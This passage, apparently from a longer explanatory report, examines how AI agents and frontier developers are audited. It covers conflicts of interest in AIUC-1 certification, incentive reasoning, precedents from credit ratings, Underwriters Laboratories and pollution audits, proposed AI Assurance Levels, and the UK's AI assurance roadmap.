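The audited company usually chooses and pays its auditor, who may fear losing the client after a bad report. Zeltser compares AIUC-1 with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when issuers paid agencies to rate their securities and the ratings became inflated. He also cites Zack Korman's argument that AIUC has conflicts of interest at every step, because it writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance.

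The most troubling of these overlaps is that AIUC helps applicants close their gaps and then tests the result. Payment card rules forbid assessors to do this. Schellman, which acts only as an assessor, describes its findings as free of conflicts of interest. Using a separate auditor reduces the conflict for policies and records, but the important evidence on prompt injection is the attack test, which AIUC runs itself.

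AIUC's founders reply that their insurance business gives them a reason to be strict, since they lose money when a certified agent fails. The strength of that incentive depends on the size of the loss. Suppose, for illustration, that AIUC earns $20,000 from certifying an agent. If passing a weak agent added $4,000 a year to insurance claims, AIUC would still profit from passing it. If it added a 5% yearly chance of a $2 million claim, the expected cost would be $100,000 a year, and AIUC would do better to fail it. The founders' reply also assumes that AIUC bears the losses, but its insurance runs through the Lloyd's of London market, so other insurers may bear them. And the reply doesn't apply to certified companies that buy no insurance, or to harm that no policy covers.

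A second reply is that buyers of AI agents helped write the standard. Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* reports that more than 100 security executives from large companies contributed. Buyers have reason to want a demanding standard, although they don't decide which agents pass.

Defenders can also point to the early days of electricity, when property insurers funded standards and certification for electrical equipment, according to Trout, who works for AIUC. Trout and colleagues cite Underwriters Laboratories, which grew out of that effort, as a model for AI. It is a good precedent for insurers funding tests, but a weaker one for AIUC's structure, because many insurers backed Underwriters Laboratories and it sold no policies itself.

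The best evidence on how to reduce the conflict comes from pollution audits. In an experiment in Gujarat, India, published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them from a central fund and had other people recheck some of their work. These auditors were 80% less likely than those under the usual system to falsely report that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories they audited then polluted less. An agent's resistance to attack is harder to recheck than pollution, but an AI scheme could copy the design by pooling fees and assigning testers at random.

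AIUC itself warned the Financial Stability Board that relying on a few assurance providers or testing methods could create "correlated false confidence". If one tester's attacks miss a weakness, every agent that tester has passed may have it, and the insurer's customers may share it too.

### Graded audits and the UK roadmap

Audits of frontier developers face a different problem, limited access. METR's reviews of Anthropic depended on what the company let it see and publish. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 paper by Miles Brundage and colleagues, proposes four AI Assurance Levels so that readers know how much confidence an audit deserves. Level 1 resembles the limited outside testing that developers already allow. The highest level would be strong enough to support an international treaty, where one side may try to deceive the other. The paper recommends Level 1 as a baseline for frontier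 AI and Level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

The levels grade how thorough the audit is, not how safe the model is. A Level 3 audit could conclude that a model is dangerous even if a Level 1 audit found nothing wrong with it. Customers may mistake a higher level for a better safety score, much as they may misread a clean SOC 2 opinion. But the proposal covers how developers use models internally and make safety decisions, which ordinary product certificates leave out.

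The UK government has focused on the auditors. Its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, published in September 2025, found that buyers struggle to judge the quality of AI assurance, and that assurance firms lack skilled staff and access to information about the systems they assess. The government planned an £11 million innovation fund and a consortium to develop a code of ethics and a skills framework, as steps towards professional certification. It thought it too early to accredit firms for AI assurance in general, because the standards they would apply were still immature. A qualified auditor would be more likely to notice that 25 recorded approvals don't show that the reviewers were careful, but could test the reviewers with dummy frauds only if a client was willing to pay for it.
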